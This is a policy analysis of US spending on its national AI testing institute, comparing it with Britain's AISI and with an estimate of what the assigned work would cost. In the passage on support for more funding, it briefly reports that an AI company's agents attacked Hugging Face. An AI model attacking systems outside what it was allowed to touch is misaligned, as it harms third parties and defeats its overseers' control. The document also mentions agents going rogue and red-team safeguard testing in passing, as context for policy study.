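The final budget differed from the request by about $1 billion. Negotiators published their agreement on 5 January 2026, three months into the fiscal year and after a record-long government shutdown. The House then approved it 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

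### The $55 million and the $10 million

The FY2026 explanatory statement, as Federal Budget IQ quotes it, sets aside "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's research and measurement science on AI. Of that, "up to $10,000,000" is for expanding the work through the institute. Anyone who gives $55 million as the institute's budget therefore overstates it more than fivefold. Most of the money is for NIST's other AI work. (NIST also publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many companies use.)

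The $55 million is a minimum and the $10 million is a maximum, so NIST could have spent less on the institute without going against the statement. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations left out this distinction in an April 2026 letter to House appropriators, which described the $10 million as "allocated" to the institute. The distinction seems to have mattered little in practice. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported in July that the institute had received $10 million in FY2026, the same as in each of the two previous years.

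NIST might be able to add to the institute's funding from its own budget. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants the US institute to be much larger, estimates that NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over about 70% of the agency's main research account. It suggests moving some of that money to the US institute, whose work overlaps with that of NIST's information technology laboratory.

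This may be harder than it sounds. Federal Budget IQ points out that agencies must follow the explanatory statement and need the appropriations committees' approval before they take money from any programme it lists. Agencies would probably also have to ask the committees before going above an "up to" figure. In FY2026, $405 million of the $1.249 billion in the research account was for one-time projects that Congress chose.

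The Institute for Progress, a think tank, lists several smaller sources. The Commerce Department has a fund for non-recurring expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year, which could pay for one-off investments. Other agencies could buy evaluations from the US institute or lend it staff, though the think tank considers these stopgaps. A bill called the EPIC Act would create a foundation that would let companies and philanthropies support NIST's work, including the US institute's. The foundation could pay for fellowships and joint projects, but some likely donors are companies whose models the US institute tests.

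### The institute's money year by year

| Fiscal year | From Congress | Technology Modernization Fund loan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 | $10 million | none | $10 million |
| FY2025 | $10 million | part of $10 million | about $15 million, if half the loan fell in each year |
| FY2026 | up to $10 million | the rest of the same $10 million | about $15 million |
| FY2027, requested | $27 million | none known | not enacted |
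| FY2027, under the stopgap in early December 2026 | FY2026 rate, up to $10 million a year | none known | about $10 million a year |

The appropriation stayed the same in FY2025 partly because Congress passed no regular spending bill and instead used a continuing resolution, which extended existing funding for the whole year.

The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects in federal agencies. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, includes the loan in its estimate of the US institute's budget, roughly $15 million for FY2026. That is a reasonable estimate of what the institute had to spend, but not of what Congress gave it. The think tank does not give an exact split between the two years, so the figure of $5 million a year is inferred from its total.

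The loan's purpose was also narrower than the institute's mandate. It predates the institute's name change in June 2025, and its terms concerned ways of evaluating AI models so that federal agencies could adopt them safely. The Institute for Progress includes it because building evaluation tools and testing models and safeguards are close to the institute's usual work. The institute may also have to repay the loan. According to the House Science Committee, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, offered an amendment on appropriations and the "reimbursement of loans" in June 2026, then withdrew it. It is not publicly clear how much the institute owes or when repayment is due.

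For FY2027 the administration asked for $27 million, which the Institute for Progress describes as an $11 million base plus a $16 million expansion. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a hearing with Michael Kratsios, divides the increase into $11 million for evaluating American and foreign AI systems and $5 million for research on frontier models, publishing the results, and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". The $11 million for evaluations is separate from the $11 million base.

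Both descriptions can be right. The request would increase the institute's funding by $16.053 million and add $0.947 million in adjustments to the existing base for NIST's AI work. Together with the current $10 million appropriation, these come to exactly $27 million. The "$11 million base" is therefore probably the current appropriation plus the adjustments, rounded up. The larger part of the expansion also rounds to $11 million, apparently by coincidence.

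The new money would support 34 additional posts, at about $470,000 each, which would presumably have to cover computing and contracts as well as pay. The administration also asked for money to publish evaluations, but two months later officials reportedly told the institute to stop publishing them.

The request that included the institute's increase would cut NIST's total funding from $1.847 billion to $853.9 million, or by 54%. Much of that drop comes from one-time projects, which made up about $663 million of the FY2026 total. Excluding them, the cut is about 28%, and more than half of it comes from ending a programme that helps small manufacturers. Funding for NIST's AI work would grow from $56 million to $73 million, while funding for quantum technology would fall by $28 million and funding for biology and biotechnology by $19 million.

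### Committee bills and the stopgap for FY2027

The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), which the committee sent to the full House on 15 May 2026, is the House version of the FY2027 spending bill that covers NIST. The committee's summary, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, lists $1.3 billion for NIST and includes investment in AI and other new technologies among the bill's aims, but it does not name the institute. Instructions about such a small unit would normally be in the report accompanying the bill.

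The House committee would give NIST almost $450 million more than the president requested, but its total includes local projects and keeps the manufacturing programme that the president wanted to end. Excluding local projects, the House Appropriations Committee Democrats count $725 million for NIST's research, slightly less than the $729 million the president requested for the same account.

This account funds the institute. The House bill could still provide the full $27 million, but NIST would have to cut other work within a smaller research budget to cover the increase. The president's request did this by cutting quantum and biology research.

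Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related* (2026) lists about $1 billion for NIST in the same House proposal, a cut of $160 million. That total seems to exclude local projects. All three figures for the House bill are defensible, but none is the institute's own budget.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81.1 billion for all the agencies it covers, compared with $77.3 billion in the House version. Its opening summary lists AI among the research fields the committee supports at NIST and two other science agencies, but gives no amount for the institute. The House and Senate would still have to agree on whatever either committee has proposed for the institute.

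None of the 12 spending bills for FY2027 had become law by 30 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits Still*. The House had passed three and the Senate none. A continuing resolution that Trump signed on 2 September funds the government until 11 December.

Another short-term funding extension is likely to follow. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate Appropriations Committee, expected it to run into February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The White House suggested 31 March, and some Democrats preferred February.

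By default, a stopgap funding bill keeps most funding at existing levels and leaves out money for new programmes, so an administration that wants an exception has to request an "anomaly" (Rosenberg, 2026, *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*). In November the White House sent Congress a 12-page list of these requests, including $5 billion for missile defence and $2 billion for NASA's Moon programme. The notable requests that Rosenberg describes do not include one for the institute.

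For the institute, this means staying at the FY2026 rate of $10 million a year, or about $2 million for the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December. The loan was for FY2025 and FY2026 only, so unless some of it is left over or NIST has found other money, the institute started the new fiscal year with about $10 million a year, down from $15 million. It can't safely hire 34 people based on a budget request, since Congress might settle on a lower figure months later.

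### Why the House bill stopped at $20 million

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363), sponsored by Obernolte with support from both parties, would establish the institute by law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee's draft text (2026) would authorise $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032, twice the current appropriation but less than the $27 million the administration requested for 2027.

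When the committee considered the bill on 25 June 2026, Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, arguing that the institute would have too many responsibilities for the lower amount. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much the institute needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He expected a better estimate by the time the bill was ready for the House floor.

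The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, came closest to explaining why the figure was not higher. He supported a larger amount and promised to work with the sponsors on it, but wanted to authorise the institute in a way that "does not undermine future progress on the bill". He did not say who or what might block a more expensive bill. His remark suggests that the $20 million was a judgement about what could pass, and nobody at the meeting is reported to have defended it as an estimate of what the work costs.

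Obernolte also tried to remove a limit on the number of "critical technical experts", specialists whom the institute could hire outside the normal civil-service rules. The draft allowed 15, with pay up to the vice president's salary. He withdrew this amendment too, again because the right number was not clear. This limit could matter as much to a testing body as its budget, since much of the extra money would be for such specialists.

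The committee approved amendments that added to the institute's work but did not change the authorised amount. The additions included research on explaining how AI models reach their outputs and an assessment of trends in AI systems that do AI research themselves.

The draft law would require the Commerce Department to report the institute's budget to Congress every year, which would clear up some of the present confusion. The institute's director could choose whether to publish an evaluation, but would need a company's consent to publish anything the company had supplied. The law would expire after five years, so the institute would have to ask Congress for a new one.

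### The other authorising bills

| Bill | Main sponsors | Authorised for the institute | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Obernolte | $20 million a year, FY2027–2032 | House Science Committee approved it 29–0 in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat | $100 million a year | Draft |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Senators Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn | No amount reported | Introduced in February 2026 |

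The Great American AI Act, the draft that would have the institute license AI auditors, is much broader. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the 269-page text would require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish assessments of their models' risks. The draft's $100 million would have to pay for licensing as well as testing, so it is not directly comparable with the $20 million in H.R. 9363.

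Trahan and Obernolte have since worked together on another bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). But by the end of November 2026, Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new version would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one, and would add rules on reporting safety incidents.

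Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February 2026. The bill would give the institute a legal basis, expand the government's authority to hire AI specialists, and require NIST to develop tools for testing and protecting AI systems. According to MeriTalk, a Senate committee approved an earlier version in 2024, but it never became law. MeriTalk's article on the new bill gives no budget for the institute.

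Another House bill, H.R. 8516, would require NIST to establish the institute "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the text that Bill Sponsor reproduces. If Congress provided no money, NIST would not have to create it.

None of these bills is known to have reached a full House or Senate vote. In August, Modern Action, which tracks legislation, still listed the June committee vote as the latest action on H.R. 9363. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

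The next Congress may be more willing to spend, since Democrats will control both chambers. According to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026), Lofgren will probably lead the House Science Committee. She said at the June meeting that she would have supported Obernolte's $100 million. But her committee can only authorise that amount. Appropriators would still have to provide the money, and Trump would have to sign their bill.

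### Support for more money, and reasons for caution

Kratsios, the administration's most senior science official, told the House Science Committee on 22 July that the institute "can certainly benefit from more resources". FedScoop reported that his main concern was recruitment, and that he wanted the institute to be able to attract talented specialists for "tours of duty", or limited periods in government.

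Obernolte told Kratsios that the institute would really need closer to $100 million a year. Kratsios is not reported to have endorsed that figure, and the administration's formal request was still $27 million. That request predated the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, whose hacking abilities made the institute's work look more urgent. OpenAI had also disclosed in the week of the hearing that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which gave Obernolte a newer example.

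Companies and outside groups have also asked for more funding. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI urged policymakers to give the institute more money and support, and put the institute's $10 million budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The Institute for Progress estimates that the work the administration has assigned to the US institute would cost $84 million a year. The 26 organisations that wrote to the House appropriators in April asked Congress to exceed FY2026 levels but named no amount. They included AI companies and trade associations as well as safety groups, so support for more funding extends beyond people who want stricter rules.

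Neither Roll Call nor FedScoop reports anyone arguing against a larger budget at either House meeting. The low figures seem to result more from slow budgeting and caution about what can pass than from a reasoned case for a small institute.

There are still reasons not to raise the budget to $100 million all at once. Obernolte could not say what the right amount was. An institute that grew tenfold in a year would have to compete for a small pool of specialists, and H.R. 9363 as drafted would let it hire only 15 of them on special terms. It also has no permanent director to decide what the money is for. And since the NSA now leads the government's classified cyber tests, Congress could reasonably ask which tests the institute should run before it pays for them. These are reasons to grow the institute over several years with a clear list of tasks, more than reasons to keep its budget at $10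 million, which the administration itself considers too little.

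## Comparing budgets across countries

AISI has several times as much money as the US institute, and more than any other national testing body with a published budget. Two press estimates of the gap differ, though both are defensible. In July 2026 Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times the American figure, and in November the Associated Press put the American budget at about one-eighth of Britain's.

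A funding gap between countries is the difference, or more often the ratio, between what two governments give their testing bodies over the same period. Its size depends on what one counts. For example, governments often announce a single sum for several years. Canada's C$50 million covers five years and comes to about US$7 million a year, which is less than the US institute's $10 million even though the announced total is much larger.

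An announced budget can also differ from what a body spends. The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) warned that its planned research budgets might not match its final accounts, because it could move money between years or programmes. The American figure is also planned spending, which Congress set as a maximum.

A testing body may also pass money on to others. AISI's £5 million Challenge Fund offers outside researchers up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. AISI's larger Alignment Project has more than £27 million, some of it from companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Adding the full £27 million to AISI's budget would count OpenAI's money as the government's,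 and might count some public money twice if AISI pays its share out of its annual budget.

Gifts in kind are even harder to compare. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, is to get £100 million in public money and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Counting the credits at face value could triple the lab's budget, though they may cost the companies much less to provide. A budget can also understate a testing body's resources if the body gets free use of a model or a state supercomputer.

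### AISI's budget since 2023

The British government gave the Frontier AI Taskforce £100 million in April 2023 as start-up money, with no fixed amount for each year. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations reported that the government had also promised to maintain AISI's 2024/25 level of annual funding until 2030. In its summary table, the think tank shortened this to £100 million with "funding secured until 2030", which is easy to misread as £100 million a year or as £100 million to last until 2030.

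In October 2025, DSIT published research plans with clearer annual figures. It had allocated £66 million to AISI for 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years, a total of £240 million over the four years. DSIT said the £240 million was to maintain AISI's current operations. The British government's financial year runs from April to March.

Under those plans, AISI's budget fell by 9% in April 2026 and would then stay flat. If prices rose by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what about £57 million bought in 2026/27. The plans cover research and development, so they may leave out some of AISI's administrative costs. They also predate AISI's move to the Cabinet Office, which presumably took over its budget.

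On 24 October 2026, four days before the autumn Budget, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for AISI's testing, research and work on technical standards in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover. In the same announcement, it gave the AI Economics Institute, a separate body, £23 million "over the next three years". AISI's money may cover the same period, but that is a guess.

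Spread evenly over the three years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, the extra £120 million would raise AISI's budget from £60 million to £100 million a year. If AISI had to spend it all in one year, that year's budget would be £180 million. Until the government publishes a yearly breakdown, £60 million is the safest figure for 2026/27, with the £120 million listed separately.

The Budget's other security programmes are easy to confuse with this money. techUK counted more than £415 million for AI security, of which AISI's share is less than a third. The rest consists of:

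- £165 million for biosecurity, including the new lab
- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to defend against cyber-attacks
- £70 million for a centre that will look for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure

Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £154 million for cyber defences, which may overlap with techUK's figures, and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit. This unit will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. Its work is close to AISI's subject but differs from testing models, and the money belongs to another body.

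### Why one ratio is six and the other eight

Neither Transformer nor the Associated Press gave AISI's budget in pounds, but their ratios make it fairly easy to infer which figures they used. In October 2026 Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million, a rate of about $1.34 to the pound. The table applies that rate to four possible British budgets and divides each by the two commonly used American figures. Congress appropriated the $10 million, and the $15 million figure adds half of a two-year loan.

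| AISI's annual budget | In dollars | Compared with $10 million | Compared with $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60 million (planned for 2026/27) | $80 million | 8.0 times | 5.4 times |
| £66 million (2025/26) | $88 million | 8.8 times | 5.9 times |
| £100 million (if the extra £120 million covers three years) | $134 million | 13.4 times | 8.9 times |
| £180 million (if it covers one year) | $241 million | 24.1 times | 16.1 times |

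The Associated Press's figure of one-eighth matches a comparison of $10 million for the American body with £60 million for the British one. Transformer's "almost six times" matches £66 million for the British body and $15 million for the American one, and Transformer says its American figure includes the loan.

Using an American figure of $15 million instead of $10 million lowers the ratio by a third, from 8.0 to 5.4. Using a British figure of £66 million instead of £60 million then raises it to 5.9. The difference between the two reports therefore comes entirely from their American figures, and their British figures slightly reduce it.

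Both American figures could have been right when they appeared, because the loan covered only the fiscal years up to September 2026.

Exchange rates matter less. At $1.25 to the pound, £60 million would be worth $75 million, and the ratio would be 7.5 instead of 8. But market rates may understate the gap between the two countries, because technical salaries are generally lower in Britain, so the same money pays for more people.

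The ratio could soon rise or fall. If Congress granted the $27 million that the Trump administration requested for FY2027, AISI's old planned budget of £60 million would be three times the US institute's, or five times if the new money raised AISI's budget to £100 million. If Congress kept to $10 million and AISI's budget rose to £100 million, the ratio would be more than 13 to 1.

### Nine countries compared

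Five of the nine countries in the next table have a known budget figure for their testing body, and only the British and American figures are for a particular recent year. The dollar amounts for Britain and Singapore use exchange rates from October 2026. Singapore's rate is calculated from the pound's value in US and Singapore dollars. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gave the latter by converting AISI's £120 million to S$205.2 million. The Canadian and Australian amounts use more heavily rounded rates.

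| Country | Sum and date | Per year | In US dollars per year | Per $1 million of GDP | Source and what the sum includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £60 million for 2026/27, planned in October 2025 | £60 million | about $80 million | about $20 | DSIT; AISI's research budget, without the extra £120 million |
| United States | up to $10 million for FY2026, plus half of a $10 million loan | $10–15 million | $10–15 million | $0.30–0.50 | Transformer; the institute alone |
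| Singapore | reported as S$10 million a year; S$50 million set-up grant in 2022 | S$10 million | about $8 million | about $13 | Centre for Future Generations for the grant, which was for the whole Digital Trust Centre |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years, from the 2024 budget | C$10 million | about $7 million | about $3 | Centre for Future Generations; the institute, probably with its outside research |
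| Australia | A$29.9 million, 2025 | unknown; about A$7.5 million if it covers four years | about $5 million on the same assumption | about $3 on the same assumption | Australian government; money for the new institute |
| Japan | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | none |
| South Korea | unknown; the director expected a sharp increase in 2026 | unknown | unknown | unknown | none |
| France | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | none |
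| India | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | none |

Singapore's two figures may describe the same money, because S$50 million over five years is S$10 million a year. The Centre for Future Generations did not know how much of the original grant remained in 2024. Singapore's centre had a broader job when it received the grant, so some of the money probably paid for research on trust and data that has little to do with frontier models.

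The Australian estimate is even weaker. Australian budgets normally set out spending over four years, but a new body may get more money at the start to cover setting it up.

A testing body whose budget is unknown may still have large resources. In Japan and France, even a published budget for the coordinating body would leave out most of the researchers, because other agencies pay them. South Korea's institute may use equipment that appears only in its host laboratory's accounts. Costs are easier to estimate for a laboratory inside government, like AISI.

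The EU's AI Office is missing from the table because it is a regulator. The Centre for Future Generations put the Office's initial budget at €46.5 million, which the EU had moved from existing budgets. That money had to cover enforcing a law and drafting codes of practice as well as testing, so dividing it by AISI's budget would not show how their spending on testing compares.

The GDP column shows each body's annual budget as a share of its country's GDP. Both amounts are in the same currency, so exchange rates don't affect the result. The GDP figures are rounded: about £3 trillion for Britain, $31 trillion for the United States, C$3.2 trillion for Canada, S$780 billion for Singapore and A$2.8 trillion for Australia.

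On this measure, Britain spends 40 to 60 times as much as the United States. Singapore is second, and the United States is last of the five, behind Canada and probably Australia. The low US ranking seems odd because most of the leading developers are based there. The Associated Press similarly observed that Britain is far less celebrated for its frontier technologies.

A scaled budget is better for judging a country's effort than for judging what its testing body can do, because a test costs about the same in a small country as in a large one. A dozen median runs of GPT-6 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range, for instance, would cost about $5,000 whether Britain or Singapore paid for them. The unscaled budget is more useful for judging whether a body can afford to build and staff such a range. Some comparisons scale by total government spending, which comes closer to what a finance ministry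 decides.

### What the better-funded body has to show for it

AISI has more staff than the US institute, though the gap is smaller than the gap in funding. Japan's institute put AISI's staff at roughly 200 in early 2026, and Transformer wrote in July that AISI had more than three times as many people as its American counterpart. Together, these figures suggest the US institute had fewer than 70. Japan's institute had about 30 staff, and the EU AI Office's safety unit, the part most like a testing body, had just over 40. No comparable counts are known for the institutes in Canada, Singapore, South Korea, France, Australia or India.

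With £60 million and 200 people, AISI has about $400,000 per person. The US institute would have about $225,000 per person if it had $15 million and 67 staff, or $150,000 without the loan. Both US figures would be somewhat higher if it has fewer staff. AISI therefore probably has more left after salaries to spend on computing, contractors and grants. The Trump administration's own request allowed about $470,000 for each new post, which is also more than either US estimate.

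These headcounts are rough because a body can borrow specialists from another agency, as the US institute might from the rest of NIST. Counting full-time and part-time staff together also exaggerates the size of the smaller body.

AISI has also published far more on frontier models, but the American and South Korean institutes have each completed dozens of evaluations, most of them unpublished. The number of published tests therefore depends on how much a body is allowed or willing to disclose, as well as on how much work it can do.

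Another possible measure comes from system cards, which developers publish with new models to describe the models' abilities, risks and test results. On Transformer's reading, the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and the US institute with finding none.

This claim rests on one news outlet's, Transformer's, reading of two documents. Transformer did not name the vulnerabilities or say how many there were, and no other count is known. Even if the claim is correct, it covers only two companies in mid-2026, when the US institute was changing directors and had reportedly stopped publishing.

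The US institute may also have made findings that don't appear in the cards, since each company decides what to put in its own card and may leave out findings that are classified or that arrived after release. A tester who judges a company's safeguards to be strong, as Anthropic said the US institute's researchers did in June, has done useful work but has no vulnerability to be credited with. AISI has a red team whose main job is to break safeguards, so one would expect its name to appear more often in a list of broken ones. The cards are some evidence that AISI's work on safeguards was more visible to the public, but they are little evidence about either institute's other work.

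### Why the money may not be the cause

More money may well lead to better testing. The Centre for Future Generations called funding a key input to talent, and talent seems to be the expensive part of testing. Running a finished range costs little compared with the months of specialist work needed to build it. Some AI companies told the think tank in 2024 that they had chosen to work with AISI because it did the best work, not because it came first. If so, a larger budget might help a testing body hire better people, whose tests would then persuade companies to share more models.

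But the US institute's history suggests that a body can get access without a budget as large as Britain's. In 2024, when the institute had $10 million a year, its director, Elizabeth Kelly, said that all the leading frontier developers had committed to work with it on testing, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The institute is in the country where those companies are based and belongs to the government that can restrict their exports, advantages that Japan or Canada could not gain by spending more.

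Money doesn't explain the difference in publication either. Administration officials reportedly told the US institute to stop publishing its reports, while its appropriation stayed the same. In Britain, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Burnham asked AISI to publish its letter warning him about the risks of advanced AI, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies. With that support, AISI would probably publish more than the US institute even if their budgets were equal.

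AISI can also plan further ahead than the US institute. It has had a planned budget up to 2029/30 since October 2025, while the US institute's funding depends on Congress each year. A researcher deciding whether to leave a well-paid job at an AI company may care as much about how long the funding will last as about its size. A smaller American budget fixed for several years might therefore help recruitment more than a larger one that could disappear after a year.

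Ministers may have increased AISI's funding partly because they liked its results. techUK, which had asked for the increase, called AISI one of Britain's most credible contributions to international work on AI. AISI had already published its tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 when the Treasury announced the extra £120 million, so that money can't explain those tests. AISI's planned budget had even fallen slightly in the year when it published its results on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber test.

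Canada is a useful comparison because its institute's annual budget is not far below the American appropriation. Canada chose to put much of its money into outside research instead of its own tests, and it has no leading developers' headquarters nearby. At roughly this level of funding, what a government asks its institute to do seems to matter more than a few million dollars either way. No other national testing body is known to have a budget close to AISI's, so there is no similar comparison for it.

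## What the assigned work would cost

One way to measure a funding gap is to estimate what a body's assigned tasks would cost and subtract its budget. This is more direct than a comparison with Britain, which can't show how much money the US institute needs because Britain may be spending too much or too little. The estimate requires a list of tasks and a price for each, and both depend heavily on judgement.

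The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that wants the US institute to be much larger, has published the most detailed estimate of the institute's costs. In 2026 it estimated that all the assigned work would cost $84 million a year and a reduced version $26 million. The institute's present funding of $10 million a year is $74 million short of the full version and $16 million short of the reduced one. IFP also counts the expired loan, which makes each gap $5 million smaller.

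### From tasks to staff to money

IFP took the tasks from the Commerce Department's June 2025 announcement of the institute's new mandate and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. It sorted them into four groups and estimated how many people each would need by speaking to members of leading evaluation organisations and looking at staffing at similar bodies, including AISI. The resulting cost is close to AISI's planned budget of about $80 million, but this is weak confirmation because IFP based its estimate partly on AISI.

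IFP estimated that each employee would cost about $350,000 a year. It started with a salary of $195,200, the 2025 pay in Washington for the top step of GS-15, the highest grade on the ordinary federal pay scale. It multiplied that by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone, a ratio it took from NIST's budget. It used the same figure for everyone, which it admits is too high for administrators and too low for senior specialists.

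It then added 10% for further overhead. Contracts and grants are 10% of the resulting total, and computing is 8%. The table applies these percentages to the four groups of tasks, assuming that the published amounts for the groups cover only staff costs.

| Item | Cost | Running total | Staff at $350,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | $3.5 million | 10 |
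| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | $28.1 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million | $41.8 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | $52.0 million | 29 |
| Overhead (10% of $52.0 million) | $5.2 million | $57.2 million | |
| Contracts and grants (10% of $57.2 million) | $5.7 million | $62.9 million | |
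| Computing (8% of $57.2 million) | $4.6 million | $67.5 million | |
| Left for leaders and support staff, with their own overhead, contracts and computing | $16.5 million | $84.0 million | about 36 |

The last row is larger than it should be. IFP says it allowed one support employee for every six to ten technical staff, or 15 to 25 people for the 149 in the four groups. That would bring the total to between $74 million and $79 million. The remaining $5 million to $10 million may be rounding or a cost that appears only in the spreadsheet behind the estimate, and IFP does call its total "up to $84M".

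The 1.8 multiplier already includes NIST's internal running costs, so adding 10% for overhead may also count some of those costs twice. Without the 10%, the total would be about $76 million.

These errors are small for an estimate of this kind. The cost per person also looks reasonable. It is about $454,000 including overhead, contracts and computing, and the administration's FY2027 budget request allowed about $470,000 for each new post. The number of people is much less certain, and IFP could only estimate it by asking around and comparing.

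### What the two versions would do

At these rates, $26 million would pay for about 57 people and $84 million for about 185. In the reduced, $26 million version, the institute would test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as help with weapons and hacking, and check for backdoors and Chinese propaganda. It would also write baseline standards and keep a small team for international standards bodies. The administration requested $27 million, which is close to the cost of this version.

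The full version would include more frequent and more varied tests. Staff would also help intelligence agencies decide what to find out about foreign AI projects, and help set up a centre where banks, utilities and other operators of critical infrastructure could report AI-enabled attacks to one another. A small team would work on AI hackathons and collaborate with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

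Transformer's comparison with AISI suggests the institute had fewer than 70 people in July 2026, so it may already have about as many as the reduced version would pay for. But at IFP's full cost per person, $15 million would cover only 33 people. The institute must therefore have far fewer than 70 people, borrow some of its staff, or spend less on each person.

IFP probably underestimates the cost of both versions because it assumes that finished tests will run for many years before they need major updates, freeing the people who built them for other work. AISI's tests have not lasted that long. Its hardest narrow cyber tasks became too easy for models in about a year, and models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. An institute that tests frontier models will therefore need test builders permanently.

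The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* gives a second estimate, with figures from mid-2025. It proposes an enlarged institute with 80 to 150 technical staff and a budget of $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set it up. IFP's $84 million falls within the annual range, but the two institutes would do different work. The Federation's proposal adds emergency assessments for the president and a highly secure computing facility. IFP's estimate has no separate set-up cost.

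### Tasks shared with other agencies

The Action Plan lists what agencies "should" do, but IFP notes that this is not legally binding, so the institute could leave some of the work undone. It also shares responsibility for much of the work. For example, DARPA leads the programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, with the institute as a partner.

IFP allows for some of this. It expects the institute to develop chemical, biological and nuclear tests with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, and it assigns few staff to general tests of ability because companies already do those well. But its list dates from 2025, and the NSA now leads the classified cyber tests, which could reduce the institute's share of that work. Since October 2026 the institute has also taken voluntary reports of incidents with AI agents, a job not on the list.

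Officials don't fully agree on what the institute is for. In January, the House Science Committee (2026) described it as a hub of expertise that tests the most advanced American and foreign models. That same month, Kratsios wanted it to concentrate on standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. By July he was asking for an institute that could test and evaluate models. An institute that wrote only standards would cost much less than $84 million, but how much less is unclear because IFP's figures group standards with test development.

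Congress hasn't settled the question with a budget either. Two people familiar with the talks told Transformer that the $20 million a year in H.R. 9363, the House bill to establish the institute in law, was the most that House budget rules allowed. If so, the figure is a poor guide to what the work would cost.

### Pay and the limits on hiring

Kratsios told the House committee in July that the experts who test AI could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop. GS-15 pay is high for a civil servant, but IFP treats it as only the midpoint for technical staff. To pay senior researchers and team leaders more, NIST would have to use special senior scientific posts or hire outside the normal civil-service rules.

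Higher pay would not change the total much. An extra $100,000 for each of 50 senior specialists would cost $5 million before related costs, or about 6% of $84 million. The legal limits on hiring could matter more, since H.R. 9363 would let the institute hire only 15 experts on special terms, about a tenth of the staff in IFP's four groups of tasks.

There is some evidence that government can hire good people anyway. AISI has about 200 staff even though AI companies pay far more, and Transformer reports that the US institute is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But interest in the work may attract a few dozen people without attracting another hundred. The "tours of duty" that Kratsios favours would make joining easier, but government would have to replace people every few years. IFP's plan to move staff from building tests to running them works only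 if those staff stay.

Another option is to employ them outside the civil service. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre for the Commerce Department. An outside organisation runs such a centre under contract, so the civil service pay scale does not apply to its staff. This would solve part of the pay problem, but the centre would need its own management and arrangements for handling classified information.

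### What it costs to run the tests

In the $84 million version, 8% for computing comes to about $5.7 million a year. At recent prices, that is probably enough for the tests researchers commonly run today.

| Test | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nine benchmarks for AI agents, nine models | about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or $2 each | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) |
| Long AI research tasks | about $4 to $90 per task, depending on the model | *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) |
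| The Last Ones, 100 million tokens | about $85 per run for Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI |
| Zero Energy | $168 (GPT-6.2 Astra) or $429 (GPT-6 Astra) for the median run | AISI |

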